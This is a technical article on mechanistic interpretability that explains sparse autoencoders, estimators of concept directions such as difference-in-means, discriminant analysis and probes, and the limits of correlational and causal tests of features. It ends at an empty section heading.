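# Causal and correlational tests of interpretability features when the true concept direction is unknown

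## Features, directions and the missing ground truth

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the computations inside neural networks. Much of the work consists of finding a pattern in a network's internal numbers, usually called a "feature", and claiming that it stands for a concept people recognise, such as the French language, the refusal of a request, or text about astronomy. Researchers test such claims in two ways. In a correlational test, they check whether the feature's values vary with the labels on a set of examples. In a causal test, they change the feature while the network runs and measure what happens to the output. Both results are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly how a real language model encodes a concept. Researchers instead estimate the encoding from prompts, and a poor set of prompts can make both kinds of test unreliable.

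### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. You can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model from OpenAI, that space has 768 dimensions.

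Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer does not simply replace one activation with the next. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

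where $h$ is the residual stream, Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and MLP is a block that transforms each position on its own. The term $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after attention has added its part. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step.) Unrolled, the residual stream at any layer is the vector the model looked up for the token at the start, plus everything the layers have added since. This is what makes interventions practical. A researcher who adds a vector after layer 8 is adding it to the same sum that layer 9 and all later layers take as their input.

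### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that such a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If $v$ is that direction, the projection $v^\top h$ (how far the activation $h$ extends along $v$) measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $v$ to the activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. The hypothesis therefore includes a claim about measurement and a claim about control, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

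*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a common formal version, in which the whole activation is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions:

$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

with $b$ a constant vector and $\alpha_j$ the amount of direction $v_j$ in this particular activation. Whether all concepts work like this is another matter. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept has a linear direction, has known counterexamples. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several, among them the days of the week, which lie around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak form, that some concepts have linear directions, has plenty of support but is very hard to refute, since any failure can count as one of the exceptions. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one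 feature and one dataset.

A second hypothesis explains why researchers look for directions instead of only inspecting the individual numbers (neurons). A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. If most concepts are absent from most text, a network can store far more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference when two of them occur together. Researchers call this superposition. Under superposition, a single neuron takes part in many unrelated concepts, which fits what researchers observe. Superposition remains a hypothesis, however, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons respond to several concepts even where the network has dimensions to spare.

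### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, one could try to recover the list. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for this. It is a second, much smaller network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. It has a large number of units, or latents, and its task is to rebuild each activation while using only a handful of them:

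$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, takes the activation $h$ and computes one number per latent. The sparsity step $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to exactly zero, and the latents left above zero are the ones that "fire". In some designs, $\sigma$ only cuts off negative values, and a penalty on the total size of $z$ during training keeps the number of active latents low. In others, called TopK, the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and discards the rest. The second equation, the decoder, has one vector in $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ for each latent. The reconstruction $\hat h$ is the sum of these vectors, each scaled by how strongly its latent fired. Training rewards a close match between $\hat h$ and $h$ and uses no concept labels. People add the labels afterwards, mostly by reading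 the passages on which a latent fires most strongly.

Each latent $j$ thus has an encoder vector $e_j$ and a decoder vector $d_j$. With a simple cut-off, the latent fires when $e_j^\top h$ plus a bias is positive, and it then adds $z_j d_j$ to the reconstruction. The encoder therefore determines whether the latent fires, while the decoder vector sets the direction of its contribution. Under TopK, firing also depends on the scores of competing latents.

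After training, a latent's encoder and decoder vectors match only partially, though some training recipes start them off identical. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, initialises the decoder as a copy of the encoder. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In published autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-9B it averaged about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was well below that throughout. A latent's decoder vector is therefore an unreliable guide to when the latent fires. In the extreme case, the decoder vector can match a concept almost perfectly while the latent never fires on that concept.

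### Astronomy under six tests

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for 83 concepts in GPT-2 small, including astronomy. Suppose a researcher thinks that latent $j$ in an autoencoder is the astronomy latent. She collects sentences about telescopes and planets and sentences about other things, runs the model on all of them and stores the activations.

She can now run three correlational tests. First, she can estimate an astronomy direction from the stored activations, most simply by subtracting the average activation on the other sentences from the average on the astronomy sentences, and compute its cosine similarity with $d_j$. Second, she can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the sentence is about astronomy, and measure its accuracy on unseen sentences. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information,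 and the probe's weights give her a second estimate of the direction. Third, she can compare how strongly latent $j$ fires on the two groups, without estimating a direction. A latent that fires on nearly all the astronomy sentences and few of the others looks like a good candidate. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) observe in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that practitioners usually pick latents by scores of this third kind and then use those latents in interventions, which the scores do not test.

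The causal tests require her to alter the model's computation. To steer the model, she adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream, $h \mapsto h + \varepsilon d_j$, on a prompt unrelated to astronomy and checks whether words like "orbit" and "telescope" become more probable. To ablate the feature, she sets $z_j$ to zero, or to its average value over some reference text, on a sentence about astronomy and checks whether those words become less probable. If she has no autoencoder, she can ablate a direction $v$ of length 1 by removing the part of the activation that lies along it, $h \mapsto h - (v^\top h)\,v$.

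An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation exactly. If a researcher ablates latent $j$ by swapping in the reconstruction without it, then compares the output with that of the untouched model, the difference includes the effect of the reconstruction error as well as that of the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without. Guo and colleagues add the error back in, so only the latent's contribution changes.

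Patching, the remaining causal test, transplants a value from one run of the model into another. She could record $z_j$ on a sentence about an observatory and insert it while the model processes a sentence about a bakery. Hoang and colleagues draw on RAVEL, a benchmark that does this with cities. The model has to complete a sentence about the country Paris is in, and the experimenter inserts the relevant part of its internal state from the same sentence about Tokyo. The intervention succeeds if the model answers "Japan" and still associates Paris with the same language and continent as before. The second condition matters as much as the first, because an intervention that changes everything at once is poor evidence about any one concept.

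### Why nobody knows the true direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) sets out two conditions that a true direction must meet when a concept is either present or absent. Projections onto the direction must separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Setting the projection to a value typical of the opposite group must also change the output in the same way as changing the concept in the input text. In a toy model, a researcher can look up the true direction because she designed the inputs and knows which column of the weight matrix belongs to which feature. She can't do this in a language model, because training adjusts billions of weights to predict text and nobody specifies a direction for any concept.

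"Astronomy" may not even be the right concept to look for. The label comes from people, and the model may divide the subject differently, for example by representing the night sky and spacecraft separately or by grouping astrology with astronomy. Lee and colleagues recount a case where the choice of label decided the result. Researchers had trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello and wanted to know whether its activations encode the board. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 percent. The network encoded the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was. Testing only for black and white would have wrongly suggested that it had no accurate linear encoding of the board. Because true concept labels are lacking, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue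 in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should ask what an interpreter can do with a method's findings instead of whether the method has recovered the real concepts.

A human concept may also correspond to several of the model's directions, as *Do You CARE to Generalize?* allows. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports two detectors of the same property, one hand-picked and one fitted to data, that both separated positive from negative cases almost without error. The cosine similarity between them was 0.11, which is close to perpendicular, so it makes little sense to ask which is the true detection direction. The same caution applies to directions that pass a causal test. A well-known direction in the residual stream makes models refuse requests or stop refusing them, but Barez and colleagues warn that this does not make it the only or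 the complete representation of refusal.

The estimated direction also depends on the prompts. Any estimate uses a finite number of them (Bal used eight with each concept and eight without), and no such set covers all the ways people write about astronomy. If the astronomy sentences also happen to be longer or more formal than the others, the estimated direction will partly reflect length and formality. Adding more prompts of the same kind does not fix this. Joshi and colleagues make the general point using sentiment and topic as an example: if the two always change together in the data, what a method recovers will not reflect either one separately.

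### Tracking, being used and being usable

"Latent $j$ is the astronomy feature" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the latent tracks astronomy, activating only when the text is about astronomy. It can mean that the model uses the latent, so that later layers depend on it to produce the output. Or it can mean that the latent is usable, so that a person who turns it up or down gets the change she wanted.

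The first two are older than sparse autoencoders. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property only if they carry information about it and the system uses that information for its task. She also requires that the activations could misrepresent the property. If a model's activations represent "waltzes" in "John danced waltzes across the room" as a verb, and the model then classifies the sentence as ungrammatical, the misrepresentation explains the error. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation from using it, and criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

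Correlational tests show only whether a feature tracks a concept, not whether it affects the model's output. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked the autoencoder's latents by an observational measure of importance. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd changed the activations much less but raised the probability to 0.403, so on this prompt that latent had been making the right answer less likely. They chose the example after the fact, and it shows only that rankings by observational importance and by causal effect can differ, not how often they do.

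Ablation and patching come closer to showing that the model uses a feature, because they remove or replace something the model itself computed. The results still apply only to what the researcher tested. If an intervention changes refusal, Joshi and colleagues would say that it does so under the tested conditions, not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism.

Even when a model uses a latent, a researcher may not be able to control the model's outputs with it. When Hoang and colleagues ablated the same latent in many contexts, the outputs seldom shifted in one consistent direction, even for latents that were interpretable and had a real effect. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) traces part of the problem to context. Across four models, interventions mostly promoted outputs that the context already supported, and the directions that promoted a concept varied considerably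 between contexts. On that account, our researcher could amplify her astronomy latent and get telescopes in a story about a clear night, but very little in a recipe for bread.

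## How a concept direction is estimated from labelled prompts

The researcher looking for an astronomy direction in GPT-2 small has two sets of activations, one from sentences about astronomy and one from other sentences. Several formulas can turn these sets into a single direction, but they can give very different estimates on the same data. Because she doesn't know the true direction, she can't pick the formula whose estimate is closest to it.

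### Four estimators

Write $\mu_1$ for the average activation on sentences with the concept and $\mu_0$ for the average on sentences without it. The difference-in-means direction is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

This is the least-squares estimate of how the concept shifts an activation, meaning that no other shift predicts activations from the labels alone with a smaller squared error. The formula has no settings to tune, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) still describes it as a common way to get a steering direction.

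Linear discriminant analysis also takes the noise into account. Astronomy sentences differ from one another in many ways, so their activations scatter around $\mu_1$, and the other sentences scatter around $\mu_0$. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how large this scatter is in each dimension and which dimensions vary together. The discriminant direction is

$$w_{\mathrm{LDA}} = \Sigma^{-1}\delta .$$

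Multiplying by the inverse covariance reduces the weight on noisy dimensions and uses correlations between dimensions to cancel noise. The formula follows from the assumption that both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. For an activation $x$, Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{concept}\mid x)}{P(\text{no concept}\mid x)} = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant},$$

because the terms that are quadratic in $x$ cancel when the groups share $\Sigma$. Under that assumption, no classifier of any kind makes fewer errors on average.

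Logistic regression, the usual choice for a linear probe, assumes only that the log odds are some linear function $w^\top x + b$. With labels $y_i$ of $+1$ and $-1$, it picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i + b)}\right).$$

If the Gaussian assumption holds, logistic regression approaches the discriminant direction as the number of prompts grows. If the assumption fails but the log odds are still linear, logistic regression finds the right weights, but the discriminant may not.

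The remaining estimator uses paired sentences. Suppose a researcher pairs each astronomy sentence with one that differs only in topic, and subtracts the second sentence's activation from the first's to get a difference $d_i$. The first principal component of the differences is the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_i (u^\top d_i)^2$. It gives the best least-squares fit when each difference is modelled as a multiple of one shared direction and the multiple can vary between pairs, so it suits a concept that is stronger in some pairs than in others. Equivalently, $u$ is the leading eigenvector of $\delta\delta^\top + C$, where $\delta$ is the average difference and $C$ is the covariance of the differences. Standard software subtracts the average before computing principal components, which removes the $\delta\delta^\top$ term and gives the direction in which the differences vary most. The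 sign of $u$ is arbitrary, so the researcher has to set it from the labels.

All four estimators agree when the noise is uncorrelated and equally large in every dimension, since $\Sigma$ and $C$ are then multiples of the identity matrix. More generally, the discriminant and difference-in-means agree whenever $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and give different directions otherwise.

### Filters and patterns

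Neuroscientists found the same disagreement when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, contrast a surgeon, who needs to know where in the brain a function resides, with an engineer building an interface that decodes a paralysed patient's intentions. The engineer only needs accurate decoding, but a surgeon who relied on the decoder's weights could cut in the wrong place.

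Their simplest example has two sensors. One records the signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other records only the heartbeat, $x_2 = d$. The best decoder subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. The second sensor gets a weight as large in magnitude as the first even though it records none of the signal.

Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights $w$ a filter, which estimates the signal from the data as $\hat s = w^\top x$. A pattern $a$ describes how the signal appears in the data, $x = a s + \text{noise}$. They prove that each filter has exactly one matching pattern if the noise is uncorrelated with the extracted signal. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data pooled together.

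It is worth applying this formula to the discriminant. If a share $p$ of the sentences contain the concept, the pooled covariance is $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$, and therefore

$$\Sigma_x\,\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \left(1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta\right)\delta .$$

The bracket is a number, so the pattern that belongs to the discriminant filter is difference-in-means, up to scale. The filter gives the best way to detect the concept, while difference-in-means gives the average change in the activations that comes with it.

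In a sparse autoencoder, a latent's encoder vector works as a filter and its decoder vector as a pattern, so it is natural to compare probe weights with the encoder and difference-in-means with the decoder. Comparing probe weights with a decoder vector compares a filter with a pattern. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make this objection precise in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* by rewriting every activation in new coordinates, $x' = Ax$. A difference of activations $\delta$ becomes $A\delta$, but probe weights $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. If $A$ multiplies one coordinate by ten, that entry of $\delta$ grows tenfold and that entry of $w$ shrinks tenfold. The cosine similarity between $\delta$ and $w$ changes, although the activations carry the same information. Principal components also depend on the choice of coordinates, as do probes trained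 with a penalty on the squared length of $w$.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept vectors in image classifiers, where researchers had mostly used the weights of a support vector machine, another linear classifier. They put concepts into the images to create a true direction for comparison. They added timestamps to some skin-cancer photographs, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and used synthetic birds whose class depended on a single body part. For each image, they calculated the true direction by subtracting the activations without the concept from the activations with it. Difference-in-means was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from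 images without it, and Pahde and colleagues suggest using them for detection.

Pahde and colleagues' ground truth is itself a difference of activations, so their experiment tests how well each method recovers the way a concept appears in a layer, not which direction later layers use. The same paper also includes a small simulation in which a model with weights $(1,-1)$ takes the activations as input. The concept lay along $(1,1)$, so it could not affect the output. They estimated the concept direction and measured the model's sensitivity along it. The sensitivity was correctly zero with difference-in-means, however they rotated the noise, but it varied with the noise angle when they used classifier weights.

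The argument for the pattern assumes that the noise is unrelated to the label. This assumption is false when a confound, such as formality, varies with the label.

### Two examples in two dimensions

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and the true astronomy direction is $(1,0)$. In example (a), the astronomy sentences are also more formal than the others, and formality shifts the second dimension by 2, so the mean difference is $(1,2)$. Difference-in-means therefore has cosine similarity $1/\sqrt{5} = 0.45$ with the true direction. The noise is uncorrelated, with variance 1 in the first dimension and 16 in the second. The discriminant almost eliminates the confound by dividing each entry of the mean difference by the noise variance in that dimension, which gives $(1, 2/16) = (1, 0.125)$ and a cosine similarity of 0.99.

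In example (b), the prompts are well balanced and the mean difference is exactly $(1,0)$. Both dimensions have variance 1, but their noise has a correlation of 0.8. Difference-in-means is now perfect. The discriminant direction is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

with a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1.64} = 0.78$. The negative weight is the heartbeat trick again. The second dimension contains no astronomy, but subtracting it removes noise from the first.

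The table adds the principal component of paired differences, assuming that the noise in the two halves of a pair is independent, so that $C = 2\Sigma$. It also gives the accuracy of a classifier that projects onto each direction, for Gaussian groups of equal size.

| Direction | Cosine with truth, (a) | Accuracy, (a) | Cosine with truth, (b) | Accuracy, (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True direction | 1.00 | 69% | 1.00 | 69% |
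| Difference-in-means | 0.45 | 62% | 1.00 | 69% |
| Discriminant | 0.99 | 71% | 0.78 | 80% |
| First component of pairs | 0.06 | 60% | 0.81 | 62% |

The principal component does badly in (a) because the second dimension is so noisy that the leading eigenvector lies almost entirely along it. Better pairs would help, because if the twins shared all their noise, $C$ would be zero and the component would match difference-in-means, including its confound.

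Accuracy does not help in choosing between the estimators. The discriminant is the most accurate in both examples, but its direction is close to the true one in (a) and far from it in (b), where it is 11 points more accurate than the true direction.

The discriminant's success in (a) was also luck, because formality happened to lie along a noisy dimension. If the variance there were 0.25 instead of 16, the discriminant would be $(1,8)$ and its cosine with the truth would fall to 0.12, far below that of difference-in-means. The data in (a) could equally have come from a model whose astronomy direction really is $(1,2)$, with no confound. Difference-in-means would then be exact and the discriminant would have a cosine of 0.55. The activations and labels would be the same in both cases, so the researcher could not use them to work out which case she was in. I see no way round this. She can judge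 which estimator is better only if she knows something about the confounds, and that knowledge has to come from outside the data, for instance from noticing that the astronomy sentences came from textbooks and the others from chat logs.

Real estimates also have sampling error and depend on how the prompts are worded. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that different prompt formats gave distinctly different directions for the same behaviour.

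### What the mean difference guarantees

Difference-in-means has one guarantee that requires very little knowledge of the model, which Nora Belrose derived in a blog post for EleutherAI. Suppose the model uses the concept through an unknown linear score $\beta^\top x + \alpha$. The model's version of the concept may differ somewhat from the researcher's. Belrose assumes only that the score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would, under any of the usual convex losses for classifiers. It follows that the difference in means $\delta$ satisfies $\beta^\top\delta > 0$.

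Suppose instead that the average score on concept sentences were no higher than on the others. Because the loss is convex, replacing each score with its group's average cannot increase the expected loss. Since the concept group's average is no higher, some single constant for both groups does at least as well as the two averages. This contradicts the assumption that the score beats a constant guess.

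Adding a positive multiple of $\delta$ to an activation therefore always raises the model's score. For any other direction, some $\beta$ satisfies the assumption but lowers the score. In example (b), a model with readout $\beta = (1,2)$ satisfies the assumption because $\beta^\top\delta = 1 > 0$. But a step along the discriminant $(1,-0.8)$, the more accurate detector, changes this model's score by $1 - 1.6 = -0.6$, which steers it away from astronomy.

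The theorem guarantees only that the effect has the right sign. The effect can be tiny, and the theorem doesn't cover side effects. In example (a), steering along $\delta$ shifts formality twice as far as astronomy.

Erasing a concept leads back to the same vector. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), ask how to edit activations so that no linear classifier can recover a label from them, while changing them as little as possible. They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, under every convex loss, exactly when all groups have the same mean. For a concept that is either present or absent, an edit must therefore remove the difference $\delta$. Projecting the activations onto the space perpendicular to $\delta$ would do that, but it isn't the smallest edit. The general LEACE formula rescales the data to have equal variance in all directions, projects, and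 undoes the rescaling. For a binary concept it reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean. The fraction measures the concept with the discriminant filter, since $\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ point the same way, and the edit then subtracts that amount along the pattern $\delta$. So the optimal eraser uses both vectors. In example (b), with the overall mean at zero, perpendicular projection sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE sets it to $0.8x_2$, the best guess from the other coordinate, and the mean squared change drops from 1.25 to 0.61.

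The "no linear classifier" guarantee is limited, because *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the two groups have equal means. Suppose that, along some direction, nine in ten concept sentences score $+1$ and the tenth scores $-9$, while all other sentences score 0. Both groups average 0, but a random concept sentence still outranks a random other sentence 90 percent of the time. Non-linear traces of the concept can also survive. A second post from EleutherAI derives an even smaller edit for cases where the label of every activation is known. With groups of equal size, this edit subtracts half of $\delta$ from the activations with the concept and adds half to the rest. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often recovered the concept better than networks trained on the original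 data, because the edit depends on the label.

### Directions from pairs of words

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) avoids some of the confounds in labelled prompts by starting from the model's output vocabulary. A language model computes a final vector $\lambda(x)$ for the context $x$, has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$, and gives each word a probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. Some word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", differ only in gender. If the differences between their vectors all point in one direction $\bar\gamma$, then the log odds of "queen" over "king" in any context are a positive multiple of $\lambda(x)^\top\bar\gamma$, so $\bar\gamma$ can serve as a probe for gender. If French text were mostly about men, a probe trained on labelled prompts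 could pick up language as well as gender, but $\bar\gamma$ would not, because both words in each pair are in the same language.

To change the output, the researcher adds a different vector, $\bar\lambda$, to the context vector. For gender, this should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds between "king" and its French equivalent "roi". Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. They show that $\bar\lambda$ must have a positive dot product with its own concept's $\bar\gamma$ and a dot product of zero with the $\bar\gamma$ of every causally separable concept.

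How the two vectors relate is a question of geometry, and training leaves the geometry open. If someone multiplied every $\gamma$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $\lambda$ by $A^{-\top}$, all the model's probabilities would stay the same, while the cosine similarities between concepts would change. Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They add the assumption that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives their concrete choice as

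$$\langle\bar\gamma,\bar\gamma'\rangle_C = \bar\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma' .$$

Under this inner product, $\bar\lambda$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$. The formula turns a filter into a vector for intervening, much as Haufe and colleagues turn a filter into a pattern, but it uses a covariance taken over the vocabulary instead of over prompts.

Park and colleagues report evidence from Llama 2 that this geometry reflects meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* counters that the perpendicular vectors appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. If so, finding two concepts perpendicular is weak evidence for the theory. Ordinary cosine similarity may also be less arbitrary than the argument about $A$ implies. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows in a simplified model that gradient descent,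 the standard training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly perpendicular in the ordinary sense.

For our researcher, the larger obstacle is practical. Astronomy has no word pairs like "king" and "queen" for gender, because no word means "telescope" without the astronomy. The derivation also applies to the model's final vectors, and she wants a direction in a middle layer, so she has to go back to using prompts.

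### More dimensions than prompts

In the two-dimensional examples, the groups overlapped and each formula had one answer. With a real model and a small set of prompts, a probe usually has infinitely many perfect answers. For example, with Bal's 16 prompts per concept and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, a probe that outputs exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on each prompt has to satisfy 16 linear equations in 769 unknowns, counting the constant $b$. Unless the activations are degenerate, the solutions form a 753-dimensional space. They exist for any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is no evidence that the probe has found anything.

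In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic regression probes for 148 visual concepts in the image classifier ResNet50, using 50 images with each concept and 50 without. Every probe separated its training images perfectly. Logistic regression then has no best solution, because doubling $w$ makes all the correct labels more probable, so the loss keeps falling and the weights grow without limit. Only the direction of $w$ can converge, and the direction it converges to depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent moves towards the direction with the widest gap between the groups, which is also the solution of a support vector machine. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, gives a significantly different direction. Two researchers using the same prompts and the same loss could therefore report different concept directions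 if they used different optimisers.

The discriminant has a similar problem. With 16 prompts, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the usual remedy is to add a constant $\kappa$ to its diagonal and use $(\Sigma + \kappa I)^{-1}\delta$. When $\kappa$ is very large, this points along $\delta$. Logistic regression also points along $\delta$ when the penalty on the squared length of $w$ is heavy. In both cases the probe's direction approaches difference-in-means as the penalty grows, so choosing the penalty's strength partly means choosing an estimator. In example (b), setting $\kappa = 1$ improves the discriminant's cosine with the truth from 0.78 to 0.93. In example (a), the same penalty lowers it from 0.99 to 0.97, and $\kappa = 10$ lowers it to 0.76.

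Researchers often choose the penalty by accuracy on unseen examples. This guards against fitting chance patterns but not against confounds, which are usually present in the unseen examples too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues demonstrated this with probes trained without any images of the concept they were meant to detect. For example, they trained an ordinary probe for horses, collected images without horses that it had wrongly marked as containing one, and used those images as the positive examples for a second probe. On unseen images, the second kind of probe detected the real concept with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes for a concept was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". This suggests that much of what an ordinary horse probe detects is whatever tends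 to surround horses in photographs.

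## What observed activations can establish in theory

A probe that detects horses by their surroundings may be good enough for detection, but a researcher who wants to steer with a feature or ablate it needs to know what effect the intervention will have. In general, observed activations determine neither the size nor the sign of that effect. A successful intervention does not establish the concept's direction either.

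### Attribution

Guo and colleagues first define the quantity that a researcher planning an intervention needs. Let $H$ be the activations of one layer at every token position after the first, joined into one vector. Let $F$ be the function the model computes from that layer onwards, so that $F(H)$ is the output of interest. In their experiments, this output is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within a task.

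An intervention replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta(H)$, where $\Delta(H)$ is the edit. Steering adds the same multiple of the decoder vector $d_j$ at the last position of every prompt. Zero-ablation subtracts $z_j d_j$ wherever latent $j$ fires, so its edit varies from prompt to prompt.

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ contains one slope for each number in $H$: the rate at which the output changes as that number increases. A small edit therefore changes the output by about $\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)$. The intervention attribution is the average of this over prompts,

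$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right].$$

Anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient for all latents with one backward pass per prompt. A researcher can then use it to estimate the effects of thousands of interventions without running them.

### Two response functions, one set of data

Suppose our astronomy researcher has no access to gradients, only a table of activations and outputs. To keep the example small, let each activation consist of two numbers, the first for astronomy and the second for formality. In her prompts the two are always equal, so $H = (X, X)$. The model's output depends only on formality, $F(x) = x_2$. Now consider a different response function,

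$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The added term is zero whenever the two numbers are equal, so $F_t$ gives the same output as $F$ on every prompt she has. Every correlation, probe accuracy and difference in means she could compute from her table is therefore the same whatever the value of $t$. But steering $x_1$ up by one changes $F_t$ by $t$.

Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues generalises this example. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, which in the example is the diagonal. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and any observed activation $x_0$, and define

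$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0).$$

For an observed $x$, the difference $x - x_0$ lies in $V$, so the added term vanishes and the two functions agree on all the data. But the gradient of $F_\zeta$ equals that of $F$ plus $\zeta$ everywhere, so if $\bar u$ is the average edit, the attribution changes by $\bar u^\top \zeta$. If $\bar u$ has a component outside $V$, setting $\zeta$ to a suitable multiple of that component can give the attribution any value. Because the added term is linear, the effect of a large edit shifts by the same amount.

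The argument requires $F_\zeta$ to be a possible response function, so Guo and colleagues assume that the class of response functions is closed under adding affine functions. This means that if the class contains a function, it also contains that function plus any linear function and constant. Assuming that the response is smooth doesn't exclude $F_\zeta$, because adding an affine function doesn't change curvature. A limit on the response's steepness would confine the effect to a range, though the range could still include both signs. The uncertainty is only about what can be learned from the table; if the model's weights are available, the gradient determines the effect.

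*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a more general result from causal inference, a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions.

How often an edit leaves $V$ depends on the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no evaluation group had more than eleven prompts. $V$ therefore had at most ten dimensions, and in the median case more than 99.9 percent of a steering edit's length lay outside it. The small groups made this almost inevitable, but spanning the whole space would be hard even with a larger set, because $H$ contains 9 × 768 = 6,912 numbers for ten-token prompts in GPT-2 small. The proposition places no limit on edits only if $V$ is the whole space, which requires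 the activations to vary at least slightly in every direction, as they do under any distribution with a density.

### Three sources of error in a probe

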